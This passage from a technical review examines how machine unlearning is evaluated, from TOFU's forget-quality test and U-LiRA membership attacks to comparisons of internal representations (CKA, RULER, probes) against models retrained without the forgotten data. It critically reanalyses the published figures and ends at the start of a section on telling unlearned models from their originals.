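Forget quality is the p-value of this test, which works out at about $2e^{-nD^2}$. A high value counts as good forgetting. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so its three tasks differ a great deal in how large a gap they can detect:

| Task | Questions | Critical gap at the 5% level | Forget quality if the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
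| Forget 1% | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Forget 5% | 200 | 0.136 | 0.0007 |
| Forget 10% | 400 | 0.096 | 0.0000002 |

A model with a gap of 0.2 from the clean model passes comfortably on 40 questions but fails badly on 400. On the 10% task, a Llama-2-7B model that had not unlearned anything got a p-value of about $2.4\times10^{-19}$, which corresponds to a gap of 0.33. On 40 questions, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.03, so a model that had forgotten nothing would only just fail. Even so, none of the four baselines that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 on the 40-question task.

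A high p-value means the test found no difference, but a test with few questions can miss a large one. To show that two models are close, the inspector would have to set the largest acceptable gap beforehand and ask enough questions to rule out a larger one. Adding questions to the existing test doesn't solve the problem, because two clean models also differ slightly and a test with enough questions would reject one of them. The gap between clean models is a better basis for comparison. When Maini and colleagues compared clean models that had trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the authors, the p-values on forget-set questions were all above 0.76.

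The test also doesn't account for which question each ratio belongs to, so if a model has forgotten one author too thoroughly and another hardly at all, the errors can cancel and the overall distribution can look right. Maini and colleagues also point out that a model that outputs gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, and so get the same truth ratios as a clean model. TOFU therefore reports a second score for general ability. On the larger tasks, the baselines that reached high forget quality had become unusable.

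### Forgetting too much

A model can also be told apart from a clean model if it does worse on the forget set. Someone who knows roughly what loss to expect on a passage the model hasn't seen can notice a passage with an abnormally high loss and infer that the developer tried to remove it.

*MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning longer texts such as news and books, has a leakage score that registers errors in both directions. A membership inference attack tries to separate forget-set passages from passages outside the training data, first on the unlearned model and then on a retrained one. The score is

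$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}}}$$

In this formula, the AUC is the probability that a forget-set passage looks *less* familiar to the model than an outside passage, the reverse of the usual direction. The best score is zero. If the clean model's AUC is 0.5, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.2 scores −0.6 because the forget-set passages still look familiar to it, while one with an AUC of 0.8 scores +0.6 because it has forgotten too much.

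Dividing by the clean model's result adjusts for any differences in subject or date between the two sets of passages, which would shift even a clean model's AUC away from 0.5. However, the score is only as reliable as the attack used to compute it. *EvoMU* (2026) uses the score to compare methods, with an attack called Min-K% Prob that judges a passage by its least probable tokens. The paper warns that the attack's results can vary a lot with the choice of passages.

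An AUC is also a kind of average, so opposite errors can cancel out. If half the forgotten passages look more familiar than any outside passage and the other half look less familiar than any, the AUC is exactly 0.5. The model would match a clean one on this score even though it treats every forgotten passage wrongly.

### Unlearning as a guessing game

Cryptographers often define security through a game in which an adversary tries to guess a secret. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, built one for unlearning:

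1. The data falls at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, the last two of equal size.
2. The developer trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set.
3. A hidden coin toss determines whether the adversary receives examples from the forget set or the test set.
4. The adversary, who also has the unlearned model, guesses which set they came from.

The adversary's *advantage* is the probability that it answers "forget set" when the examples came from the forget set, minus the probability that it gives the same answer when they came from the test set. Tu and colleagues average this difference over all possible splits of the data and take the absolute value. An advantage of 0 means the adversary does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. Their Unlearning Quality is 1 minus the advantage of the best possible adversary.

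Retraining scores exactly 1 on this measure, whatever the attack. Each split has a mirror image in which the forget set and the test set are swapped. Retraining uses only the retain set, so it produces the same distribution of models in both cases, and an adversary biased towards certain images gains as much in one split as it loses in the other. Tu and colleagues therefore use one random split and its mirror image in their practical version, the SWAP test. They show that with two unrelated splits, under mild conditions, some adversary has an advantage of 1 against retraining itself.

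They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The plain membership score in the table is 1 minus the AUC of an ordinary attack:

| Method | Unlearning Quality | Plain membership score |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.993 | 0.488 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0.888 | 0.244 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.709 | 0.325 |
| No unlearning | 0.587 | 0.380 |

The plain score ranks doing nothing above every method except retraining, and it ranks the method that did best in the game last. But 0.587 is a high score for a model that has unlearned nothing, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to weak attacks. Better attacks could only lower these figures, so each is an upper limit on the true quality.

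They also prove that a method with $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishability limits the advantage to

$$2\left(1-\frac{2-2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right)$$

With $\delta=0$, the limit is about 0.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and 0.92 when $\varepsilon$ is 1. When $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.1, the limit exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Tu and colleagues checked the theorem on models with $\varepsilon$ between 50 and 600 and found that quality fell as $\varepsilon$ rose. This suggests that the measure behaves sensibly, but the theorem sets no meaningful limit at such values.

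The game cannot detect damage that affects all data equally. A network with random weights behaves the same on the forget set and the test set, so no adversary has an advantage against it, and it scores as well as a retrained model.

### One example at a time

Many membership attacks apply a single rule to every example, such as a cut-off on the loss. But some photographs are easy to classify even for a model that wasn't trained on them. Suppose a clean model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one photograph and 0.3 on another, while an unlearned model gives 0.6 on both. Both models average 0.6, but the difference on each photograph can reveal that the unlearned model was once trained on it.

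Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built an attack with a separate rule for each example, called U-LiRA. The tester trains many models on data that includes the example, and applies the unlearning method to each. The tester also trains many models without the example. Each model gives some probability $p$ to the example's correct label, which the tester records as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Fitting a normal curve to each group gives means $\mu_U,\mu_C$ and variances $\sigma_U^2,\sigma_C^2$. If the suspect model's value is $o$, the estimated probability that it once trained on the example is

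$$\frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_U,\sigma_U^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_U,\sigma_U^2)+\mathcal N(o;\mu_C,\sigma_C^2)}$$

If unlearning were perfect, the two curves would coincide and the answer would always be one half. The attack can identify the example from a value that is too low for a clean model as reliably as from one that is too high.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, then ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per classifier, producing 10,240 unlearned models. Each forget set held 200 images from one class. With no unlearning, U-LiRA and a single-rule attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After the two best methods, SCRUB and an approach that drives many weights towards zero, the single-rule attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times larger. The two attacks ranked the methods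 in a similar order, so an attack that needs less compute may be enough for choosing between methods. However, it understates how exposed the data is.

The average change in exposure was also misleading, because every method made some forgotten images easier to identify than before. Many retained images became more exposed too. After a version of gradient difference, U-LiRA did better than before on nearly 70% of them, perhaps because gradient difference trains on the retained data again.

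Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2, a language model, on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers and 300 planted ones. The planted items were random strings, private facts such as a salary, and falsehoods such as the claim that the moon is made of cheese. In their main test, U-LiRA's accuracy never dropped below 80% on the private facts or the falsehoods. On the random strings, U-LiRA was least accurate after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth pass, it was as accurate as before unlearning began, because the model had over-forgotten the strings.

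Stopping unlearning earlier would not suit every example, because examples reach the right point at different times. Hayes and colleagues tried removing each random string from the unlearning process once its loss matched the clean average. The loss on many of the removed strings kept rising because the updates for the remaining strings affected them too, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

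### Privacy and closeness to retraining

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that U-LiRA mixes two comparisons. A suspect model that never trained on an example has still unlearned other data, which can change its outputs. But U-LiRA's reference curve for this case comes from retrained models that have not unlearned anything. The paper's framework, RULI, therefore has two games.

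In the privacy game, the attacker has only the unlearned model and must decide whether an example was in its forget set or never in its training data. In the efficacy game, the tester sees a model's output for one example and must decide whether it came from a model that had unlearned the example or from a clean model. Someone who asked for their data to be deleted would care most about the privacy game, while an inspector checking a claim that the unlearned model is equivalent to a retrained one would care about the efficacy game.

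Results from the two games can differ widely. $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning removes a model's smallest weights and fine-tunes it on the retained data. Against this method on CIFAR-10, RULI's accuracy was 54.4% in the privacy game and 81.1% in the efficacy game, compared with 65.5% and 67.4% against SCRUB. A method can therefore make forgotten examples fairly hard to identify and still produce a model that is clearly distinguishable from a retrained one.

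Earlier studies mostly tested random forget sets, in which few examples are strongly memorised. Naderloui and colleagues instead combined images that an ordinary membership attack identified with confidence with well-protected ones. Using 90 models to build the reference curves, they measured the share of forgotten images the attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. After gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning, the attacker identified 7% of a random forget set and 22.75% of the memorised images in the mixed set. After SCRUB, the figures were 3% and 8.5%. On the mixed set, the two methods were almost equally far from retraining in plain accuracy, about 7.5 points, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed which method left people more exposed.

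Averages hid damage to retained data too. After $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning, accuracy on the retained images was 94.8%, compared with 99.8% for a clean model. On the strongly memorised images among them, accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 96.2% for the clean model.

For text, Naderloui and colleagues used NPO or gradient difference to make two small language models, GPT-2 small and the 70-million-parameter Pythia, unlearn short sequences. In the efficacy game, RULI was correct up to 90% of the time. They warn that testing each example this way may be impractical for production-scale language models. It could be practical on TOFU, where 90 fine-tuning runs would take about 15 hours at the speed Lanyon and colleagues reported, plus the time for unlearning.

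### Slightly altered inputs

A model might match a clean one on the forgotten examples and still behave differently close to them. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, tested this in January 2026 by adding small perturbations to forgotten images, often too slight for a person to notice. For an image with label $y$, an unlearned model $m$ and a clean model $a$, they compute

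$$r=\frac{P(m(x')=y)}{P(a(x')=y)}$$

over random perturbed versions $x'$ of the image. They call a ratio above 1 residual knowledge, because the unlearned model recognises altered versions of the image that the clean model misses. Below 1, the unlearned model has forgotten too much.

On CIFAR-10, the task was to forget half the images in one class. The ratio stayed well above 1 after fine-tuning on the retained data alone. It was below 1 for gradient ascent and Selective Synaptic Dampening, even with no perturbation. Hsu and colleagues report a ratio above 1 for more than 7% of forgotten images at a perturbation size of about 0.03. Their own method, RURK, which raises the loss on perturbed forget-set images, kept the ratio near 1 for very small perturbations and lowered it for larger ones. They consider a low ratio tolerable because the model no longer recognises the images, but such a model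 still differs from a clean one.

They also offer a proof that such disagreement is inevitable. Inputs are points on a sphere with many dimensions, and the proof assumes that the two classifiers disagree on at least half of it. In high dimensions, a region that covers half a sphere comes close to almost every point on it, so almost any image has a near neighbour on which the two models disagree. If the models satisfy $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishability, the proposition puts the probability of a disagreement, either on the image or within a small distance of it, at no less than roughly

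$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}$$

"Inevitable" is a strong word here, because the guaranteed probability is about 3 in 100,000 at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, and zero when $\delta=0$. The assumption is also demanding, although most points on the sphere look like noise rather than photographs, and two good classifiers may well disagree on noise.

The result doesn't contradict the formal guarantee, which applies to distributions of models, not to a particular pair. A clean model trained from another seed would also recognise some altered images that the first one misses. In their main comparison, Hsu and colleagues set the clean model's ratio to exactly 1, its ratio to itself. The 7% would be easier to interpret alongside the corresponding figure for a second clean model.

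### Benchmarks and their reference models

Because so many measures are available, researchers have begun to test them. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) combined nine unlearning methods and 16 evaluations in one framework covering TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and released more than 450 model checkpoints. It rates each metric on faithfulness and robustness. A faithful metric distinguishes models that have the knowledge from models that lack it. A robust metric's result still holds after someone briefly retrains the model on the forgotten material or stores its weights at lower precision.

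*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extended this to models that take images as well as text, and rated 13 metrics on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the most faithful, but less robust than the plain truth ratio. Membership inference metrics held up worse under retraining than under lower precision. BLEU, a simple measure of word overlap, had the highest overall rating, and Min-K%++, a membership inference metric, had the lowest. These ratings come from a single base model and may not carry over to others, but they suggest that an inspector shouldn't rely on forget quality alone.

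The clean model's answers also depend on how the inspector asks. In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) studied language models that sort bank customers' requests into 77 categories, such as a lost card. They removed all training examples of some categories and fine-tuned a clean model on the rest. It still sorted 21% to 31% of the deleted requests correctly, because the category names revealed the answer. When Wu and Lim replaced the names with meaningless codes, its accuracy dropped to zero. An unlearned model that gets none of these requests right therefore matches the clean model when the categories have codes, but has forgotten too much when they have names.

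Wu and Lim compare whole probability distributions, request by request, so errors on different requests can't cancel. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In one test the original model was 0.608 away from the clean one, and SimNPO reduced that distance by 59%. When they restricted the same models to 12 categories, the deleted ones plus a random selection of others, the original distance was much smaller and SimNPO reduced it by 32%. SimNPO met their criterion in 19 of 20 models. However, the criterion requires only a reliable improvement without much loss of accuracy or calibration on retained data, and doesn't specify how close the result must come to the clean model.

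The choice of data to be forgotten matters even more. When Wu and Lim removed four of the 77 categories, the median distance between the original and the clean model on the deleted requests was 0.477. It was only 0.035 when they removed a random 5% of the examples, which is a similar share. For the one model that they also retrained from several seeds on the same data, the effect of removing random examples was at most about twice the variation between seeds. With an effect this small, the original model would look nearly clean in an average comparison of outputs, so a developer who had done nothing could pass.

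## Comparing internal representations with those of a clean model

Two models can give the same answers and still compute them differently. An inspector with access to the weights can run the forget set through an unlearned model and a clean model and compare their activations. This can reveal differences that are lost when the final step turns activations into answers. But the activations of two separately trained networks can differ even when the networks do exactly the same thing.

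### Different networks, different coordinates

Suppose a network has two hidden units, and for some input the first has activation 1 and the second 0. Swapping the two units along with all their connections leaves the outputs unchanged, but the activation vector changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0. Which unit takes which role depends largely on the random initial weights, so networks trained from different seeds have different internal coordinates.

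In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) measured how the random seed affects the similarity of internal representations in small classifiers. Pairs of clean models from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.431. An original model and a clean model from the same seed averaged 0.993, although only the original had trained on the forget set. An inspector who ignored seeds would therefore accept the original model and reject a clean model from a different seed.

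One remedy is to train the original and the clean model from the same seed, so that their coordinates stay close. Another is to compare examples within each model. Swapping units doesn't change how similar two patients' activations are, so an inspector can check whether both models place the same patients close together.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) applies this second idea to a whole set of examples. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' activations for the same examples, one row per example, after subtracting each column's average. In its linear form, the measure is

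$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a uniform rescaling.

Clean models trained from different seeds score below 1 on this measure too, and *AI Engram* (2026) treats their score as the highest an unlearned image classifier can realistically reach. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) used CKA to compare original, unlearned and clean models layer by layer. The early layers were very similar in every pair, and most of the differences were in the later ones. The paper concludes that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the clean model's internal representations. This holds if success means suitable outputs, but an inspector testing whether a model is equivalent to a clean one would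 treat the difference as evidence against equivalence.

### RULER

CKA gives one number for a whole set of examples, so it can't show what happened to one person's record. Cosma and Finke therefore designed measures that work record by record. They used ten tabular data sets, including census, medical and bank data, and a network with two hidden layers. For each data set, they used ten seeds to train original models on all the records and clean models without 1%, 5% or 10% of them. That gives 100 comparisons for each unlearning method at each fraction.

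Let $s(x)$ be the cosine similarity between the unlearned and the clean model's activations for record $x$, taken at the last hidden layer. Both models come from the same seed. The main measure is

$$M_2=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D_f}s(x)-\operatorname*{median}_{x\in D_r}s(x)$$

$M_2$ should be zero if the unlearned model matches the clean one equally well on forgotten and retained records. A negative value means the match is worse on forgotten records, which Cosma and Finke interpret as residual memorisation.

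They tested four methods: gradient ascent, NegGrad+ (a form of gradient difference), fine-tuning on the retain set alone, and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the original model to match its outputs on retained records and differ from them on forgotten ones. On average, all four passed the output tests. They preserved accuracy on retained records, and a membership attack was right between 48.6% and 53.9% of the time. Yet $M_2$ was negative for every method at every fraction. The difference was significant in 10 of the 12 combinations under a mixed-effects model, which accounts for similarity among results from the same data set. The exceptions were gradient ascent at 1% and 5%.

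A fifth method, Bad Teacher, trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forgotten records. It also passed the output tests, and its $M_2$ was significantly negative at all three fractions, ranging from −0.0031 to −0.0048.

The output test was fairly weak because its membership attack applied a single rule to every record, and Hayes and colleagues found that attacks of this kind understate exposure. A stronger attack might have revealed differences in the outputs too, so the results don't show that the differences existed only inside the network.

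### Testing the RULER result

The effects are very small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.002 on a scale where identical directions score 1. They also depend on the choice to subtract a median from a mean in $M_2$, because the two can differ even when both groups of records have identical values. Suppose five retained records have similarities of 0.999, 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.972. Their median is 0.998 and their mean is 0.993. A forget set with the same five values would get an $M_2$ of −0.005, a larger gap than any that Cosma and Finke report for the four main methods.

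Their data has this shape. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, most retained records are close to that limit, and a few match poorly and pull the mean down. Cosma and Finke report what happens when they subtract the retained records' mean instead. The table gives both versions of $M_2$ in thousandths, with an asterisk for significance at the 5% level in a test that pools all 100 comparisons:

| Method | Baseline | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
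|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Median | −0.77* | −0.97* | −1.67* |
| | Mean | +0.40 | +0.53 | −0.17 |
| NegGrad+ | Median | −4.70* | −2.03* | −1.71* |
| | Mean | −2.42* | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Fine-tuning | Median | −1.12* | −1.34* | −2.10* |
| | Mean | +0.13 | −0.03 | −0.64* |
| SCRUB | Median | −1.21* | −1.22* | −2.07* |
| | Mean | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.61* |

All 12 results are significant in the pooled test when the retained records are summarized by their median, but only three are when the mean is used, and five change sign. Cosma and Finke prefer the median because poorly matched retained records lower the mean enough to hide the effect. They use the mean for the forget set so that every forgotten record counts, including outliers, but outliers then hardly count in the retained set. Comparing the two means is fairer, and it removes the evidence for most of the 12 combinations.

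They also ran a control with pairs of clean models, computing $M_2$ for all 45 pairs among the ten seeds on each data set. The 450 values were centred roughly on zero, so the measure isn't negative for every pair of models. However, the models in each pair have different seeds, and their similarities average about 0.43, far below the upper limit that helps to produce the skew in the main experiment. A bias of one or two thousandths would probably also be hard to see in these values. A closer control would use the same models as the main experiment but treat a random group of retained records as the forget set. If $M_2$ were also negative for that group, the effect would be unrelated to forgetting.

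$M_2$ usually stayed negative in other checks, which varied the forgotten records and the learning rate, but these also used the median, so they don't answer the objection. At 10%, Bad Teacher's effect is about twice as large as any other method's, which makes it less likely to be an artefact of the skew alone. However, Cosma and Finke don't give its value with the mean.

Pairing the seeds worked in the main experiments because every training step used the entire data set, so there was no random order to vary. When Cosma and Finke trained with minibatches of 128 records instead, $M_2$ became positive for three of the four methods, at about 0.005 to 0.006, and for NegGrad+ it was no longer significant. Removing records changes which examples share a minibatch, so the original and the clean model diverge despite their common seed. Large networks are trained on minibatches, so $M_2$ in its present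 form would not work for them.

Even a reliably negative $M_2$ would not necessarily mean that the model remembered anything. Another of their measures, $M_3$, compares each forgotten record's similarity to the clean model before and after unlearning. On average, all four methods moved the forgotten records further from the clean model than they had been in the original model. Some of the difference therefore comes from the unlearning itself, and would show that the model was modified rather than that it still knew the records. However, $M_3$ has no baseline for retained records, which may have moved away as well.

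### Similarity within a single model

$M_4$ needs no clean model. For each forgotten record, it finds the most similar retained record inside the unlearned model. Let $n(x)$ be that similarity, and for a retained record let $n(x')$ be its similarity to the nearest *other* retained record. Then

$$M_4(x)=\frac{\text{number of retained records } x' \text{ with } n(x')\le n(x)}{|D_r|}$$

A model's score is the average over its forgotten records. A forgotten record that blends in with the retained ones should have a score of about 0.5. Cosma and Finke interpret higher scores as memorisation and lower ones as a sign that unlearning pushed the record too far away.

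On the tabular data, $M_4$ averaged slightly above 0.5, but the difference was not significant. Its value depended mostly on the data set. It was about 0.60 on breast cancer data, and on each data set the clean models scored much like the unlearned ones. A clean model therefore does not always score 0.5, and an inspector without a clean model for comparison could mistake an ordinary feature of the data for memory.

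The measure gives clearer results on images. Before unlearning, ResNet-18 networks scored close to 0.5 on three image datasets, so $M_4$ detected no memorisation to remove. The scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.16 after NegGrad+, and to between 0.11 and 0.37 after SCRUB. Both methods therefore left a strong trace in networks where $M_4$ had detected none.

Cosma and Finke report the reverse for faces. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify gender from 4,324 photographs of 158 people, then removed every photograph of certain individuals. The original model's $M_4$ was 0.94 when the photographs to be removed made up 1% of the total, 0.77 at 5% and 0.73 at 10%. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning left it between 0.70 and 0.91. At 1%, NegGrad+ lowered it to 0.65 and SCRUB overshot to 0.24. They conclude that the model had memorised people's identities and that no method fully removed them.

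This conclusion is hard to accept without a clean model's $M_4$, which the paper doesn't report. Because every photograph of a chosen person is in the forget set, the nearest retained photograph always shows somebody else. A high score therefore means that the network represents these faces as unusually similar to other people's. If the network had memorised identities, a person's photographs should be close to each other and further from everyone else's. The chosen people may simply have had faces that were easy to classify by gender, in which case a clean network would place them near other faces too. The experiment also had only five seeds, too few for any of the scores to be statistically significant.

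### Features that survive behind a changed classifier

Probes also avoid the coordinate problem, because the tester trains a new probe for each model. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* used probes on image classifiers, with the original model and a clean model as references.

An image classifier computes a score for each class $k$ as $w_k\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the last layer of activations, called features, and $w_k$ is the class's weight vector. Late in training, the features of each class gather around their average $\mu_k$, and $w_k$ comes to point from the average of all classes towards $\mu_k$, a pattern called neural collapse. After unlearning, the features of the forgotten class still formed a cluster, but the class's weight vector no longer pointed towards that cluster. The paper calls this *feature–classifier misalignment*.

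It also proves that the last layer can produce this result by itself. If the original model has fully collapsed and its features stay fixed, one version of gradient ascent gives the forgotten class the weights

$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

The vector now points directly away from the forgotten images, so the model, which classifies by comparing directions, never assigns them to their class. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, training a model on random labels for one forgotten class reduced its accuracy on that class to zero and left its accuracy on the other classes at 92.9%. Applying the same method to the last layer alone also reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, with 93.4% on the others. All the features in this second model were still exactly those of the original, which comparing accuracy would not have revealed.

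A probe can recover the forgotten class from such features, and the clean model's score is the baseline. These are the probe's accuracies on the forgotten classes, in per cent:

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| Clean | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 |
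| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 54.7 |

When one CIFAR-100 class was forgotten, the probe scored higher on the clean model than on the original or any of the unlearned models. The unlearned models' high scores are therefore not evidence that they retained information about that class. When 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes were forgotten, the models from all three unlearning methods scored more than 24 points above the clean model, which is much stronger evidence that features learned from the forgotten images survived. Removing 20 classes, related or unrelated, leaves a clean model with less data from which to learn useful features, so a difference between it and the unlearned models is easier to detect.

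The paper's remedy ties each class's weights to the average of its features during unlearning. Combined with UNSIR, it lowered the probe's accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class from 85% to 31%. The paper counts this as an improvement on the clean model's 77%. It may be an improvement for capability removal, but an inspector could more easily tell the model from a clean one, because 31% is further from 77% than 85% is. The remedy also doesn't always work. Combined with random labels, it left the probe at 86%, and the model still classified 81% of the forgotten images correctly.

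Unlearning can also damage features. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) compared unlearned image models with clean ones and found that the clusters collapsed and looked very different from the clean model's after gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn (a variant that changes only selected weights). However, random labels and SalUn left the clusters largely intact in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, so a method's effect on features seems to depend on the network, the data or the settings.

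### Auditing by information decomposition

For language models, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, proposed a measure that compares the unlearned model with its original. Let $Y$ be 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. Let $B$ and $U$ be the original and the unlearned model's activations for that text. The mutual information $I(Y;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. It can't exceed one bit, because $Y$ is a yes-or-no label. The decomposition divides the information into parts:

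$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{only }B}+I_{\text{shared}},\qquad I(Y;U)=I_{\text{only }U}+I_{\text{shared}}$$

Goel and colleagues call the shared part "residual knowledge" and the part found only in the original model "unlearned knowledge". To estimate the shared part, they train a simple probe on each model's final layer to predict $Y$, and penalise the two probes for disagreeing. The measure concerns membership in the forget set, so a high value doesn't mean that anyone could extract the forgotten answers.

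They applied it to TOFU with models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For comparison, they included a model trained without the forgotten authors. The results for Llama, in bits, were:

| Method | Only in the original | Shared | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
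| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Clean model | not reported | 0.002 | – |

Models unlearned with any of the five methods shared far more membership information with the original model than the clean model did. This held for both Gemma and Qwen, and gradient ascent always did worst. The amount of shared information correlated with how well two attacks recovered forgotten material, at 0.45 to 0.71 depending on the attack and the model family. For a standard membership attack, the correlation was only 0.24 to 0.51.

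The numbers are less reliable. By the first equation, the two parts should add up to $I(Y;B)$, which depends only on the original model and so should be the same for every method. But their sum, shown in the last column, ranges from 0.63 to 0.89. Unless the original model differed between rows, the estimates must be off by as much as a quarter of a bit.

The clean model's near-zero score is surprising too. In Goel and colleagues' examples, texts outside the forget set include questions about retained authors. A clean model was trained on those authors but not on the forgotten ones, so one would expect its activations to separate the two groups. The authors' names in the questions could also help a probe separate them. RMU's low score is surprising for a similar reason, since RMU trains a model to give all forget texts nearly the same activation, which should make them easy to recognise. The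 ranking of methods may still be right, but an inspector shouldn't expect every clean model to score 0.002.

### Large language models

No published study appears to compare the activations of an unlearned large language model, text by text, with those of a model pretrained without the forgotten material. Existing evidence covers parts of this comparison.

Goel and colleagues exclude the forgotten authors only from the clean model's fine-tuning data, which is enough because those authors are invented. They also compare a single score instead of the activations themselves. Cosma and Finke computed $M_2$ on a small language model, a version of BERT that predicts missing words in clinical notes. When they removed 5% of the documents, $M_2$ was −0.048 after NegGrad+ and +0.033 after fine-tuning. Both values are much larger in magnitude than those on tabular data, but they have opposite signs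 and varied a good deal between runs.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used more powerful probes on unlearned models. They trained a small decoder on each layer to write out the answers to 80% of the forget-set questions, then tested it on the other 20%. When asked which year a television presenter hosted a stag party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at a late layer gave the correct year, 2005. The paper compares the decoders with the original model and with the unlearned model's own answers. Neither comparison shows how much a decoder would recover from a clean model, which could be a lot on TOFU. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model fine-tuned without the forgotten authors often answered questions about them correctly, including some whose answers seemed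 hard to guess.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model's activations can contain information that its outputs don't reveal. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible token. Suppose that every entry of $Wv$ is the same for some direction $v$. Moving the activation along $v$ then changes all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model could therefore store a forgotten fact along $v$ without affecting its next token. The proof doesn't show that any unlearning method does this.

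A direct comparison may be easier when both models start from the same pretrained network, because their coordinates should stay close. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence of this on TOFU. They ran a clean 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the forgotten authors, replaced its activation for the latest token at one layer with the original model's, and let the clean model complete the computation. Its accuracy on the next token of the correct answer rose from 61% to 100%. For many tokens, the replacement worked from layers much earlier than the last few, where it would be almost certain to work because little computation remains. The earliest layer at which it worked varied widely.

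The experiment compares an original model with a clean one. Taking the activations from an unlearned model instead would test unlearning more directly. If the clean model then produced answers it couldn't give by itself, the unlearned model's activations must have contained them. A failure would be harder to interpret, since unlearning might have changed the coordinates and left the information in a form the clean model couldn't use.

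Any such test would also have to allow for variation between clean models. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured this variation in the outputs of models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on invented facts and built its clean counterpart by repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. Low-precision arithmetic made the training slightly random. When they rebuilt the clean models, the loss on individual facts, adjusted for the base model's loss, changed by as much as 0.93 at the 90th percentile, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. Two language models trained with the same seed therefore may not stay as close as Cosma and Finke's small networks did.

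Yang and Yeung also found that some unlearned models were close to the clean model on the phrasings used in training. On new paraphrases of the same facts, however, their loss was 2.82 lower than on facts they had never been trained on, so the models still retained those facts. For the same reason, an inspector comparing activations would also need to test paraphrases.

The high cost of retraining explains part of the gap in the evidence. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) treats a clean model trained from scratch as unavailable and instead uses the original model's activations on names absent from its training data. But researchers have built suitable clean models at smaller scales. Lee and colleagues pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on English but not Korean, and a 300-million-parameter model on addition and subtraction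 but not multiplication or division. The Hubble models have up to 8 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning 19 small clean models for TOFU takes only a few hours, so compute is hardly an obstacle. A researcher could give the unlearned model and the clean models paraphrased questions about the forgotten authors, then measure whether the unlearned model's activations are further from the clean models' activations than the clean models' activations are from each other.

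## Telling an unlearned model from its original

Few unlearned models have a clean counterpart, so three groups have instead compared unlearned language models with their originals. All three found differences. In the most detailed of these studies, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise an unlearned model from the text it writes or from its activations.

### Detection from written answers

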